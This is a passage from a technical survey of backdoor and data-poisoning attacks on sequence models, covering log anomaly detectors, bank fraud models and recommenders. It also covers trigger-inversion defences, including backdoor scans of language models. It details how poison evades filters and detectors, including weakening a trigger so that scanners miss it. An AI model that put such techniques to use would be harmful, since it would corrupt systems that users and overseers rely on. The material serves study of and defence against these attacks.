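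The clean OC4Seq figures for BGL are somewhat suspect. The rates of 98.00 and 32.65 match 49 out of 50 and 16 out of 49, so they may come from about 50 sequences instead of the 10,000 in the test set. Even 10,000 tampered sequences are not 10,000 independent tests, since they are all made from the same 50 base sequences.

An attacker who could spread the abnormal entries out over time might not need the backdoor. If each of the six entries went into a separate base sequence and the detector judged each sequence independently, the rates in the table imply that clean Deep SVDD would miss all six about 91% of the time on BGL and 99.6% on Thunderbird. Clean OC4Seq would miss all six 100% of the time on BGL and 27% on Thunderbird. All four figures are higher than the backdoor's success rate with six entries in one sequence. The backdoor is useful only when the abnormal actions have to happen together,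 which Cheng and Yuan argue is common because real attacks often take a series of coordinated steps.

### Lost recall and a rigid trigger

On sequences without a trigger, three of the four poisoned detectors found about as many anomalies as the clean ones. For the fourth, OC4Seq on Thunderbird, recall (the share of anomalies caught) fell from 82.80% to 70.60%, or from 414 to 353 of the 500 abnormal sequences in the test set.

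The same detector's precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also rose from 82.47% to 91.45%, which implies about 33 false alarms instead of 88 among 5,000 normal sequences. A detector that flags fewer normal and abnormal sequences has probably become less likely to flag sequences in general, so some of the backdoor's apparent success in this case may be unrelated to the trigger. The customer might still not notice the change without a clean model for comparison.

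The trigger is also much harder to produce than a rare merchant code. Anyone can append a code to any history, but this attack needs one of 50 particular sequences, with 34 entries in the right places and the abnormal ones in the slots. Cheng and Yuan substituted entries in recorded sequences. On a running system, other programs write to the same log, and a single extra message would shift every later entry by one position. Cheng and Yuan did not test partial matches or base sequences that were not in the poison, so it is unclear how exact the match must be.

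They also tried only one poison rate, 10%. Much lower rates have worked on related data. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports working backdoors with as little as 0.001% of the training data poisoned, though its detectors read summaries of network connections, not sequences of events.

The same group's next attack, *BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, December 2024), targeted image detectors. Nobody appears to have tried the method on purchase histories. A cardholder would have to build the whole base sequence purchase by purchase.

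### Fraud that becomes training data

Some attackers can poison a detector without direct access to its training data, because the victim adds the attacker's events to that data itself. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, studied banks that regularly retrain their fraud detectors on recent transfers. The attacker controls some customers' accounts through malware and imitates those customers' habits. If the bank's model accepts a fraudulent transfer, the bank records it as legitimate and later trains on it. The attacker then moves to larger sums.

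The bank applies the false labels by mistake, and the attacker can influence labels only by avoiding detection. The attack uses no trigger. It aims to gradually shift the model's boundary between fraud and normal behaviour, whereas Cheng and Yuan's backdoor leaves the boundary roughly in place and makes exceptions for particular sequences. The models' input combines each transfer with summaries of the customer's past, so the results apply to tabular data rather than event sequences.

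Paladini and colleagues simulated the attack with 30 victims, using two sets of real transfers from an Italian bank (583,920 and 470,950 transfers). An attacker who knew everything about the system went unnoticed and stole up to a million euros. Attackers with partial or no knowledge had to test transfers on a surrogate model first. The bank's models detected these attacks between 55% and 91% of the time, but often only after weeks, and average losses ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000.

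These totals include money from the first accepted transfers, which were plain evasion, so they don't show how much the retraining contributed. Thirty accounts are a tiny part of a bank's data, so their transfers may barely change the model. But an accepted fraudulent transfer also enters the customer's history, which may make the next large transfer look less unusual even if the model never changes.

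As a defence, Paladini and colleagues altered random legitimate transfers to resemble such frauds and added those the model missed to the training set, labelled as fraud. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the theft entirely and otherwise cut the average loss by 32% to 96%. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. For a bank that blocks thousands of genuine payments a day, an 83% increase could cost more than the fraud.

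Attack detectors in industrial plants have a similar weakness. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes detectors that predict sensor readings and retrain periodically on new ones. The poisoned readings must get past the current detector, and an attacker who doesn't know the retraining schedule has to inject them several times.

### Anomalies that enter the training data by accident

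A one-class detector's training data can also be contaminated without an attacker. Log data rarely come with labels, so unnoticed failures end up among the "normal" training sequences. Dietz, Klede and colleagues (2026), in *ContraLog*, measured the effect on logs from HDFS, a distributed file system. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect detector, fell from 83.1 with clean training data to 73.5 when 3% of the data were abnormal, and to 62.1 at 5%.

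False alarms rose from about 5% of normal sequences to 33%, judging by their published precision and recall and a test set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal sequences. An operator would soon notice a monitor that flagged a third of ordinary activity. Cheng and Yuan's poison made up 10% of the training data, yet the F1 score of their detectors fell by three points in one case and stayed level or rose in the others. The two studies used different logs and detectors, but the smaller effect fits the design of Cheng and Yuan's attack, which adds variants of normal behaviour instead of samples of abnormal behaviour.

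Heavier contamination can make a detector almost useless. In *LogPurge*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained LogBERT, a Transformer for logs, on normal sequences only and then on contaminated data. The last column shows the result after they filtered the data with their own method.

| Log | F1, normal data only | F1, contaminated data | F1 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 93.8 | 63.3 | 78.6 |
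| Liberty | 98.5 | 24.8 | 90.7 |
| Internet provider | 99.3 | 5.5 | 71.0 |

In the public Liberty log, 19% of the training sequences were abnormal. The published shares for the other two logs conflict, with 7% or 14% for BGL and 54% or 16% for the internet provider's log. On the provider's log, the contaminated model detected fewer than 3% of the anomalies.

The type of detector can matter as much as the amount of contamination. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, August 2026) compared eleven detectors on data from a water treatment testbed, which consists of continuous sensor readings rather than log events. An LSTM trained to reproduce its input had the best F1 on clean data, 0.881, but adding attack data equal to 1% of the training set cut it to about 0.440. Methods that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in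 the training data did even worse, since one stored attack can make every similar attack look normal. Four methods that rely on broader summaries of the data lost at most 0.068 in F1 at any contamination level up to 10%, though they started from lower scores.

### Filtering the log before training

LogPurge, Zhang and colleagues' filter, groups similar log sequences and shows a few representatives of each group to a large language model, which judges whether the group is mostly contaminated. It drops the groups judged contaminated, turns errors on a labelled validation set into written rules for the next round, and splits the remaining groups more finely to find anomalies hidden among normal sequences. On Liberty, it kept 92% of the normal sequences, and 99.6% of what it kept was normal.

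Such a filter looks for signs of failure, and Cheng and Yuan's variants contain no abnormal messages, so LogPurge would probably keep most of them. An older filter, Pluto, might remove them by accident, because it discards groups whose sequences closely follow a single pattern. Zhang and colleagues criticise it for this, since normal messages can be just as repetitive. A search for near-duplicates would also find 200 sequences that share the same 34 entries, but it would find many harmless ones too, because many normal HDFS sequences follow a fixed format, as Dietz and colleagues observe. Filtering does not help if the customer cleans the data and then gives them to a dishonest contractor who adds the variants.

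Another precaution is to freeze part of the detector before an attacker can influence it. *NLLog* (2026) represents a session as a weighted average of its messages, with rarer messages counting for more. If the system recalculated rarity at every retraining, an attacker could make a suspicious message count for less by repeating it. Freezing the message counts from a trusted early period limits this. The stronger threat to NLLog came during use, when an attacker padded a session with normal messages until the abnormal ones hardly affected the average. This attack also consists largely of normal events, and it requires no access to training.

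Recent evaluations mostly leave out such attackers. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (October 2026) assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs, timestamps or labels, and leaves poisoning to future work. However, it notes that if a detector builds its vocabulary and message weights from the same stream it scores, an attacker could change both without altering any labels.

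## Conditional poisoning of recommenders through injected click histories

An online shop's recommender learns from strangers' clicks and purchases, which are recorded as event sequences with products as the codes. The shop therefore has to let anyone who can open an account add to these records, whereas the owner of a server log can restrict which programs write to it.

### The next click is the label

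A next-item recommender predicts what a customer will choose next. If a customer looks at cutting oil, then an angle gauge, then a digital caliper, that history gives two training examples, one for predicting the gauge from the oil and one for predicting the caliper from the oil and the gauge. In use, the model scores the products in the catalogue and displays the K with the highest scores, where K is often 10 or 20.

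Whoever controls an account chooses both the input and the label, which a bank customer usually cannot do. The distinction between clean-label and dirty-label poison nearly disappears, because the account did make the fake customer's clicks, even though they are misleading evidence of taste.

The attacker's main difficulty is creating enough fake accounts. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *IndirectAD* that on a platform with a million users, a poison rate of 1% requires 10,000 fake accounts and 0.05% requires 500. Many sites also limit registrations from one device or IP address.

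Most attacks of this kind aim at global promotion, which means getting a target item $t$ into as many customers' lists as possible. Conditional promotion aims only at customers who have just chosen a trigger item $g$. If $\mathrm{Rec}_K(H)$ is the list that the model displays after history $H$, the attacker wants to raise

$$\Pr\big[t\in \mathrm{Rec}_K(P,g)\big]$$

for ordinary earlier histories $P$, and to leave other lists alone. This is a backdoor. A seller of hose clamps, for example, might want the clamp to appear whenever someone has viewed the best-selling caliper. The seller doesn't have to do anything at that moment, because innocent customers supply the trigger themselves.

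### Early global attacks searched over groups of items

A shop sells more items than a bank has merchant codes. A standard set of Amazon beauty products has 12,101 items, so an attacker choosing ten clicks to inject has about $7\times10^{40}$ possible histories to search. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LOKI, an attack that made this search manageable with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. LOKI sorted similar items into groups. The program chose a group for each click, and the attack then drew an item from that group. With 20 groups, there would be about $10^{13}$ sequences of ten choices.

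The reward had to show how a fake history would change the recommender, but the attacker could not retrain the shop's model. LOKI used several local recommenders as surrogates and estimated the effect of retraining them. For one added example $z$ among $N$, the estimated change in the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This differs from the one-step shortcut that Wallace and colleagues used on text, because $H$ takes account of how sharply the loss curves in each direction. LOKI also assumed that the attacker could read every user's full history, which few shops would allow.

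### DDSP: promoting an item without spoiling the list

DDSP (Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Sequential Poisoning) needs less information. In *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate model on 10% of the real interactions, data an attacker might collect from public reviews. The surrogate was SASRec, a Transformer for recommendation. They then added fake users equal in number to 1% of the real users.

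Attacks of this kind usually try to solve the bilevel problem described earlier. Zhao and colleagues argue that its two objectives, promoting the target and recommending accurately, conflict. Let $y_{ui}$ be the model's score for user $u$ and item $i$. A common attack loss adds up

$$g(y_{ui}-y_{ut})$$

over the items $i$ in the user's current top list, where $g$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Gradient descent lowers this loss by raising the target's score and also by lowering the scores of the listed items, which probably include what the user really wants. DDSP replaces it with

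$$L_{\text{attack}}=\sum_u\sum_{i\in \mathrm{Rec}_K(u)}(y_{ui}-y_{ut})^2 .$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this as promoting both items, which is only partly right because it also lowers the preferred item's score. For example, if a preferred item scores 3, the target scores 1, and both scores can move freely, a gradient step of size 0.1 changes them to 2.6 and 1.4. The advantage is that this loss stops changing the scores once they are equal, while the older loss keeps pushing them apart after the target has overtaken the preferred item. DDSP also trains on the ordinary recommendation loss, which raises the preferred items' scores again. A further term moves the target's embedding towards those of the preferred items and away from those of the other items.

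The surrogate then writes the fake histories. It starts with a random item, lists likely next items, adds one, and repeats. Because training has taught it to favour the target, it would tend to choose the target again and again. DDSP therefore scores each partial history $s$ by

$$r(s)=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i\in s}y_{ui}+\lambda\,D(s),$$

where $D(s)$ is the average distance between the embeddings of its items and $\lambda$ sets the weight on diversity. It also excludes items already in the history. A diverse history links the target to more products, and every step selects a real item, so there is nothing to round.

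The table gives results for SASRec and for CL4SRec, a recommender with a different training method. The target columns show how often the target appeared in a real user's top ten. Accuracy is how often the user's actual next item appeared in the top ten.

| Products and victim | Target, no attack | Target, best earlier attack | Target, DDSP | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, DDSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
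| Beauty, SASRec | 0.01% | 3.51% | 4.29% | 7.70% | 7.32% |
| Sports, SASRec | 0.03% | 2.98% | 5.94% | 3.68% | 3.55% |
| Toys, SASRec | 0.02% | 4.30% | 4.66% | 8.33% | 8.17% |
| Beauty, CL4SRec | about 0% | 2.67% | 3.17% | 7.56% | 7.33% |
| Sports, CL4SRec | 0.06% | 3.27% | 4.07% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Toys, CL4SRec | 0.05% | 4.06% | 4.32% | 8.27% | 8.00% |

On sports products, the poisoned SASRec recommended the target item to more users than it did the correct one. DDSP beat the best earlier attack by a wide margin on this dataset. Its lead was small on toys, where an earlier attack did better in lists of 20. Each dataset had only one target item, chosen from the least popular, so the results might differ for another product.

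The diversity rule accounts for part of the attack's success. With SASRec and a simple greedy search, it raised the target's rate from 3.34% to 4.04% on beauty products and from 4.61% to 5.46% on sports products.

Zhao and colleagues judged stealth by recommendation accuracy, which is a weak test because an analyst can't use it to distinguish an effective attack from an ineffective one. On beauty products, filling fake histories with random items barely promoted the target, yet it lowered SASRec's accuracy from 7.70% to 7.30%, slightly more than DDSP did.

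### One item before the target

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, October 2026) tested conditional promotion on generative recommenders. These models generate the code of the next item one token at a time, as a language model generates text, instead of scoring the whole catalogue. A separate network derives the codes from product descriptions or video content, so similar items can share tokens. In one example, an angle gauge (104, 196, 253) and a caliper (104, 186, 66) have the same first token.

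The attacker can inject histories, see the catalogue and query the recommender, but cannot see its parameters or the item codes. Zhang, Duan and colleagues paired targets from the least popular 20% of items with triggers from the 20 most popular. They then compared two simple kinds of poison, a random history followed by the target and a random history followed by the trigger and then the target.

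They measure how many percentage points higher the target's hit rate is with a poisoned model than with a clean one. Both models are given the same histories, all of which end in the trigger. The table shows this difference for top-ten lists. The last column is for AlignPoison, which also selects the items before the trigger.

| Data | Poison rate | Random history, no trigger | Random history, then trigger | AlignPoison history, then trigger |
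|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Micro-videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| Micro-videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Inserting one popular item made a nearly useless attack work. Every test history ends in the trigger, which favours this poison, but this is also the case the attacker cares about. Doubling the amount of poison slightly weakened two of the attacks on micro-videos. The results have no error margins, so small differences in the table may be noise.

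By definition, a backdoor promotes its target only after histories that contain the trigger. Zhang, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their target may also have become more visible after histories without the trigger. They set aside such histories to check this but report no results for them. They did measure the accuracy of top-ten lists on ordinary histories, which went from 8% to 9% on industrial products at a 1% poison rate, from 13% to 12% on office products and from 6% to 5% on micro-videos. This measures whether customers still got good recommendations, but not whether the target was among them.

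### Scoring histories without gradients

AlignPoison looks for contexts in which real customers are likely to meet the trigger. The probability that a natural history ends in a short prefix $Q$ and then the trigger $g$ is

$$\Pr(Q,g)=\Pr(Q)\,\Pr(g\mid Q).$$

The attacker knows neither factor but can estimate both from the recommender's replies. If an item keeps turning up in recommendation lists, it is probably popular. If the trigger ranks high in the list that follows $Q$, the model considers it a natural next step. AlignPoison discards every prefix after which the trigger doesn't appear, and scores the others by

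$$U(Q)=\phi(\text{rank of } g \text{ after } Q)^{w_r}\cdot \mathrm{pop}(Q)^{w_p}.$$

Here $\phi$ decreases as the trigger's position gets worse, $\mathrm{pop}(Q)$ is the geometric mean of how often the items in $Q$ appeared in the replies, and the exponents set the weight of each factor. The attack then distributes its fake histories over the prefixes in proportion to $e^{U(Q)/\alpha}$. If two prefixes score 0.8 and 0.3, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of the histories when $\alpha=0.5$ and 99% when $\alpha=0.1$. On office products, an intermediate value of $\alpha=0.5$ worked best.

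The industrial data have 3,686 items, which can form about 13.6 million ordered pairs. AlignPoison considers only pairs suggested by the recommender's lists and needs no gradients, surrogate model or trial retraining. On micro-videos, 100 queries produced a rise of 22.5 points, compared with 23.2 for the full search.

The largest gain over the best competing method was 16.3 points, for top-20 lists on industrial products at a 0.5% poison rate. Choosing the history mattered less when there was more poison. On office products at 1%, random histories did slightly better than AlignPoison's in lists of three and five. (Two of the competing methods have identical figures at every list length for industrial products at 1%, which may be a copying error.)

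On office products at 0.5%, choosing prefixes only by popularity raised the hit rate in top-three lists by 4.8 points, less than the 10.0 points from random histories. Using the trigger's rank alone raised it by 11.2 points, and using both signals raised it by 16.6. The score $U$ estimates how often a context will occur and how naturally the trigger fits it, but not how much the poison will change the model there. The experiments show that AlignPoison works, but the probability formula does not guarantee it.

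With the trigger added, DDSP's click histories did about as well as random ones on the industrial products dataset and worse on the other two. DDSP was designed to reach all users, so this is not a fair test of how well it does its own task.

### Few poisoned histories against many clean ones

A popular trigger occurs in many clean histories, which should outweigh the poisoned ones. The most popular trigger in the industrial data occurs more than 2,300 times. If the 1% rate applies to the 36,619 training interactions, the attacker injected about 370 histories, or 18 for each of 20 triggers.

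In a churn model, 18 relabelled histories among 2,300 would shift the share of customers labelled "left" by less than one percentage point. In a recommender, the 2,300 clean examples are split among many next items. If they were spread evenly over 1,000 items, each would follow the trigger two or three times, and the target, with 18 examples, would rank first. Real choices are less even, but the target only has to reach the top ten.

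Zhang, Duan and colleagues instead credit the choice of context, ruling out simple frequency because the triggers occur far more often than the poison. But the poison should be compared with how often each other item follows the trigger, and they don't give those counts. The success of random histories also suggests that the link from trigger to target accounts for much of the effect. Counts don't fully explain the results, though. The triggers in the micro-video data occur only 300 to 500 times, so the poison was a larger share of their occurrences, yet the rise was much smaller.

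### What the detectors missed

Zhang, Duan and colleagues tried two detectors on AlignPoison. One, from 2015, links users to the items they chose and spreads suspicion through this network from a few starting accounts. With a threshold that flagged 1% of real users, it flagged 0% to 1.2% of fake ones, no better than chance. The other measured how far each history's internal representation lay from those of clean histories. Its ROC-AUC was 0.64 to 0.71 for AlignPoison, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 for a cruder attack that fills histories with popular items. The second detector is therefore less effective against AlignPoison, but still better than chance.

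Simpler checks might do better, such as a table of how often each item directly follows another. In the micro-video data, a target originally appears between one and five times. At a 1% poison rate, it would gain about 19 appearances, all immediately after the same popular video, and the table would show that increase.

The fake histories are also short, with at most two items before the trigger and the target. Zhang, Duan and colleagues removed users with fewer than five interactions from the Amazon data before injecting the poison. Applying the same filter again after injection would delete all of AlignPoison's fake users. An attacker could pad the histories, but each account would then need more clicks, and the extra items might weaken the effect.

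### A trigger item as a bridge

IndirectAD, the attack by Mao and colleagues, also uses a "trigger item", but its role is to link the target item to the intended audience during training. The attacker picks an item that is easy to promote to that audience and puts it in fake profiles together with the target, so that the recommender treats the two as related. A customer doesn't have to choose the trigger item for the attack to work, so this is global promotion within a chosen group of users. The three recommenders tested use data on which items a user chose and ignore the order.

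The attack selects the bridge by taking one optimisation step towards promoting each candidate and keeping the one whose loss falls most. Searching all 20,679 books took about 12,200 seconds. Searching only the 500 most popular took 496 seconds and kept 95.5% of the effect.

On Amazon books, IndirectAD put the target into the top 20 for 1.14% of the intended audience with ten fake users (0.1%), and for 0.38% with five. An earlier attack reached none of the audience with either number. The published percentages for this experiment are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests an audience of 1,050 people. Ten fake users would then have reached 12 real users, and five would have reached four. In another experiment at 0.1%, with a randomly chosen audience, IndirectAD had a smaller advantage, reaching 0.74% compared with 0.31% for the earlier attack.

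Mao and colleagues also tried the 2015 detector, which scored an ROC-AUC of at most 0.22. A score this far below 0.5 means that it usually ranked fake users as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing the ranking would give at least 0.78, so the fake profiles were still distinguishable from real ones. A detector based on how often pairs of items occur together scored 0.72 at a 0.1% poison rate. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items, its score fell to 0.61 and the hit rate fell from 0.74% to 0.40%.

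In other recommender backdoors, the trigger is outside the customer's history. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) puts the trigger in the title of the promoted product, where a recommender built on a language model will read it. With 1% of the training data poisoned, one such model chose the marked product from a list of candidates at least 95% of the time. In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is a fake user connected to the target items. Both attacks require somebody to place the trigger when the model is in use, a step that AlignPoison leaves to ordinary customers.

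### Altering the histories of real users

An attacker can also change real users' histories instead of creating fake users. Mao and colleagues cite a 2013 attack in which researchers injected false clicks into users' activity on YouTube, Google and Amazon. Later methods choose the false items more carefully. One from 2021 uses the gradient-sign step described earlier for card purchases, adapted to a catalogue of items.

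*Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents CREAT, an attack that replaces one or two items with the target item in 10% of the training histories. It chooses the positions by reinforcement learning, which rewards placing the target among items unlike it, so that the target is linked to many different tastes, and penalizes changes that take a history too far from the original. The attacker needs the recommender's design or a good copy of it, and access to other people's records.

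For beauty products of medium popularity, CREAT put the target into the top ten for 26.0% of users of a Transformer recommender, compared with 1.1% for the best alternative attack. For films of medium popularity in a large set of ratings, CREAT reached 26.3%, while the best alternative, which simply added the target along with popular films, reached 24.3%. For unpopular beauty products, CREAT reached 20.0% with the Transformer but only 1.0% with a recurrent network. Training designed to resist altered histories lowered CREAT's hit rate by about 27%, a smaller drop than for the other attacks.

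Ten per cent of the beauty data is more than 2,200 real customers, while DDSP needed about 220 fake ones on the same data. The two attacks used different recommenders and targets, so their hit rates are not comparable, but breaking into 2,200 accounts is harder than opening 220. An insider with write access would not need to do either. CREAT has no trigger, and it again aims to promote the target to everyone.

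### Popular triggers and the case for rarity

The earlier results on bank data and DNA favoured triggers that are rare in clean data, but AlignPoison's triggers are among the most common items in the catalogue. These findings are compatible because many different items follow a best-selling product in clean data and compete as predictions, whereas clean examples in the earlier tasks supported one of two answers. The trigger and target also still rarely occur together.

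How common the trigger should be depends on the attacker's purpose. A loan applicant supplies the trigger personally and would prefer that nobody else did, so a rare code is ideal. A seller wants strangers to activate the backdoor, so a more common trigger can be better even if it works less reliably. A trigger that occurs five times can produce at most five useful recommendations, while one that occurs 2,300 times and raises the recommendation rate by 43 percentage points could produce about 1,000.

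No experiment covered here compares rare and popular triggers on the same recommender, and a rare trigger might well produce a larger rise for each customer who encounters it. AlignPoison shows that a trigger need not be rare when the model ranks thousands of possible next events. A defender who looks only for rare codes would miss its triggers. Bank models that predict the next purchase might have the same weakness, although a list of a thousand merchant codes contains fewer competing options than a shop's catalogue. For a model that only predicts whether a customer will leave or repay, there is still reason to use a rare code, or a rare combination of common codes, as the trigger.

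## Finding a backdoor in a discrete sequence model

Counting codes will not reveal a trigger made of popular items or show what the model has learned. To find that out, a defender has to try possible triggers on the model itself, a search called trigger inversion. The defender faces the same difficulty as the attacker, which is choosing among tokens that have no gradients. But the defender's model is fixed, so testing a candidate trigger needs no retraining.

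### Trying every code

The simplest search appends each code in turn to 1,000 held-out histories and records how many predictions move to each class. For the 344 codes in the churn data, at the earlier speed of 10,000 histories a second, it would take this long:

| Codes in the trigger | Candidates | Model evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 344 | 344,000 | 34 seconds |
| 2 | 118,336 | 118 million | 3.3 hours |
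| 3 | 40.7 million | 40.7 billion | 47 days |

A defender can save time by first testing each candidate trigger on 20 histories that the model puts in the other class. A trigger that works 90% of the time will almost certainly flip at least 12 of them, so only candidates that flip that many need the full test. Screening every triple this way would take about 23 hours.

Testing single codes would reveal the rare-code triggers of Ermilova and colleagues wherever the triggers work well, including those planted by changing two rows of the embedding table. Testing pairs of codes would reveal the random two-code patterns and the trigger of the three-headed model, because the search uses only the model's outputs.

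Popular codes are harder to find than rare ones because an attacker has to use more of them. On the churn data, Ermilova and colleagues needed four or five popular codes to match the effect of one or two rare ones. Trying every combination of four codes would take 44 years, but a defender could search only popular codes, which Ermilova and colleagues define as those that make up at least 1% of purchases. If 20 codes qualify, trying all combinations of four would take 4.4 hours, and trying all combinations of five would take 3.7 days.

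Fragments of a long trigger may also reveal it. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans the whole vocabulary of text-to-image models for triggers hidden in small add-on weights. Its top candidates included pieces of longer triggers and tokens with similar embeddings, and most of these activated the backdoor on their own. Attackers can suppress such clues by training the model to ignore partial triggers.

A search that only appends codes will miss triggers that depend on anything else. An insider's trigger might work only at the start of a history, or only after a cash withdrawal, and so change too few of the 1,000 predictions to stand out. The log backdoor of Cheng and Yuan needs 34 entries in the right places, so this method would not find it. In a model like PRAGMA, the trigger could be an amount or a word in a free-text field rather than a code.

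For a recommender, the defender must check which items enter the recommendation list. With the 3,686 industrial products used to test AlignPoison, trying every single item takes 3.7 million evaluations. An unpopular product that appears mainly after one best-seller would stand out, but many genuine accessories would show the same pattern.

### Clean models have triggers too

A code can move most predictions to one class even in a model that nobody poisoned, so finding such a code doesn't prove poisoning. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 unpoisoned image, text and security models and found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to positive film reviews made one classifier label 90% of them negative. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 triggers.

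Bank models probably have such natural triggers too. Fursov and colleagues changed most of a clean model's predictions by appending a single purchase, although the most effective code could differ between customers. Weak models probably have more natural triggers, for the same reason they are probably easier to backdoor. A very rare code could also have a strong effect by accident, because training has barely adjusted its embedding.

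A bank could handle this by running the same search on several models it has trained on trusted data. If a code flips 90% of predictions in the suspect model and 85% in the clean ones, it is a general weakness. If it flips only 10% in the clean ones, it is much better evidence of a backdoor. The general weakness still needs fixing, since an attacker can exploit it without poisoning anything.

### Searching with soft tokens

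Exhaustive search becomes too slow for large vocabularies and long triggers. The alternative is to treat the trigger $t$ as an unknown and optimise it. For each class $y$, the defender minimises the average loss on $k$ clean examples with the trigger inserted:

$$L_{\text{inv}}(t,y)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}L\big(f_\theta(x_i\oplus t),\,y\big).$$

If some class reaches a far lower loss than it would in a clean model, the defender flags the model as poisoned.

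In 2022, Shen and colleagues searched for triggers using soft tokens, which are blends of token embeddings, with one for each of ten trigger positions. The possible blends form the convex hull of the token embeddings. With three tokens, the hull would be a triangle with real tokens only at its corners. The model is trained only on real tokens, so its behaviour on other blends is largely arbitrary. A search can therefore find a blend with almost no loss even in a clean model, which leads to false alarms.

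As with the attacker's soft tokens, a high temperature tends to produce blends, and at a low temperature the search gets stuck. Shen and colleagues therefore started high and checked the loss at regular intervals. They halved the temperature if the loss was below a limit. If it was above the limit, they multiplied the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and added random noise to the weights' logits. For example, the temperature might fall from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, then rise to 1.25 because the loss had gone above the limit.

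This works because the defender knows roughly how low the loss should get, which is unknown in most optimisation problems. The attacker trained the model to have a very low loss on the real trigger, so a search that settles at a higher loss has not found it.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 1,584 language models from TrojAI, the US research programme described by Reese and colleagues. About half of the models had backdoors. The method classified 90.5% to 97.5% of the models correctly, depending on the task, compared with 78% to 90% for the best alternative. A scan took between 3 and 10 minutes on one graphics processor. In a smaller test, keeping the temperature fixed cut accuracy to about 60%, mainly through false alarms. When the temperature could be lowered but not raised again, the method missed 20% to 30% of the backdoors, compared with 5% to 15% for the full version.

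These results depended on models other than the one being tested. Shen and colleagues set the detection threshold using models they knew to be clean or poisoned. For review classifiers, they also used a clean model to make sure the words they found were neutral. A bank with only a single suspect model has no known models for setting the threshold and no clean model for comparison.

An attacker can also evade the method by training the trigger less thoroughly. When Shen and colleagues stopped lowering the trigger's loss once it reached 0.5, detection accuracy was 80% to 85%, and the attack success rate was 79% to 85%. When they stopped at 1, detection accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, close to guessing, and the attack success rate fell to between 43% and 53%. They consider such an attack ineffective, but that success rate might be enough for a loan applicant who needs only one approval.

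Once defenders have a trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. Shen and colleagues retrained poisoned models on a tenth of the original data, inserting the recovered trigger into a fifth of the examples and keeping all labels correct. Attack success rates fell from at least 96% to between 3% and 9%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. A bank could retrain its model in the same way using a suspicious merchant code. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) also retrains on recovered triggers, but it generates them with a language model, and there is no obvious equivalent for purchases.

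For models that generate sequences, Reese and colleagues search for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. They try every token as the start of an output and check whether, across many harmless prompts, the model continues it with the same tokens at unusually high probability. The number of starting tokens to try grows with the size of the vocabulary but not with the length of the trigger. This might work for an event model that predicts several future purchases, but a churn classifier has only two possible answers, so there is no hidden output to find.

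### Telling a planted trigger from a natural one

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, tried to find backdoors in language models without any clean model for comparison. Their example is a classifier of film reviews with the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made it label every negative review positive. They scored each of about 30,000 tokens by

$$M(z)=\text{average of }\big(p_{\text{true class}}-p_{\text{target class}}\big)$$

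over clean reviews with the token $z$ added, so a lower score means a stronger trigger. "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. Among three-token candidates, the real trigger ranked 1,892nd. The best score was also no guide to whether the model was poisoned. It was −0.999 in the poisoned model and −0.997 in a clean one.

Li and colleagues added a penalty for triggers that work in the way ordinary evidence does. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector that a middle layer produces for an example $x$ from another class, and let $x'$ be a real example of the target class. The new score is

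$$J(z)=M(z)+\lambda\cdot\text{average of }\cos\big(\phi(x\oplus z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big).$$

The cosine compares the change that the token causes with the direction from $x$ to a real member of the target class. In a credit model, a payment to a debt-collection agency would probably move a customer towards people who really defaulted, and the penalty would be large. A planted code can change the answer by moving the vector in some other direction. In the review model, the penalty raised "seriously" to second place and lowered "Effective" to 2,354th. (Some published ranks don't match the scores beside them. "MUST" has a better combined score than "infectious" but a worse rank.)

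They tested two versions. One builds the trigger from real tokens, adding one at a time and keeping the 20 best candidates. The other uses gradient descent to find embeddings that don't have to match any real token, so it can detect a backdoor but can't recover the trigger's tokens. The table compares both versions with their rerun of the 2022 method. A backdoor counts as found only if the method also identified the attacker's class.

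| Method | Backdoors found, film reviews | Clean models flagged | Backdoors found, question topics | Clean models flagged | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 1,400 |
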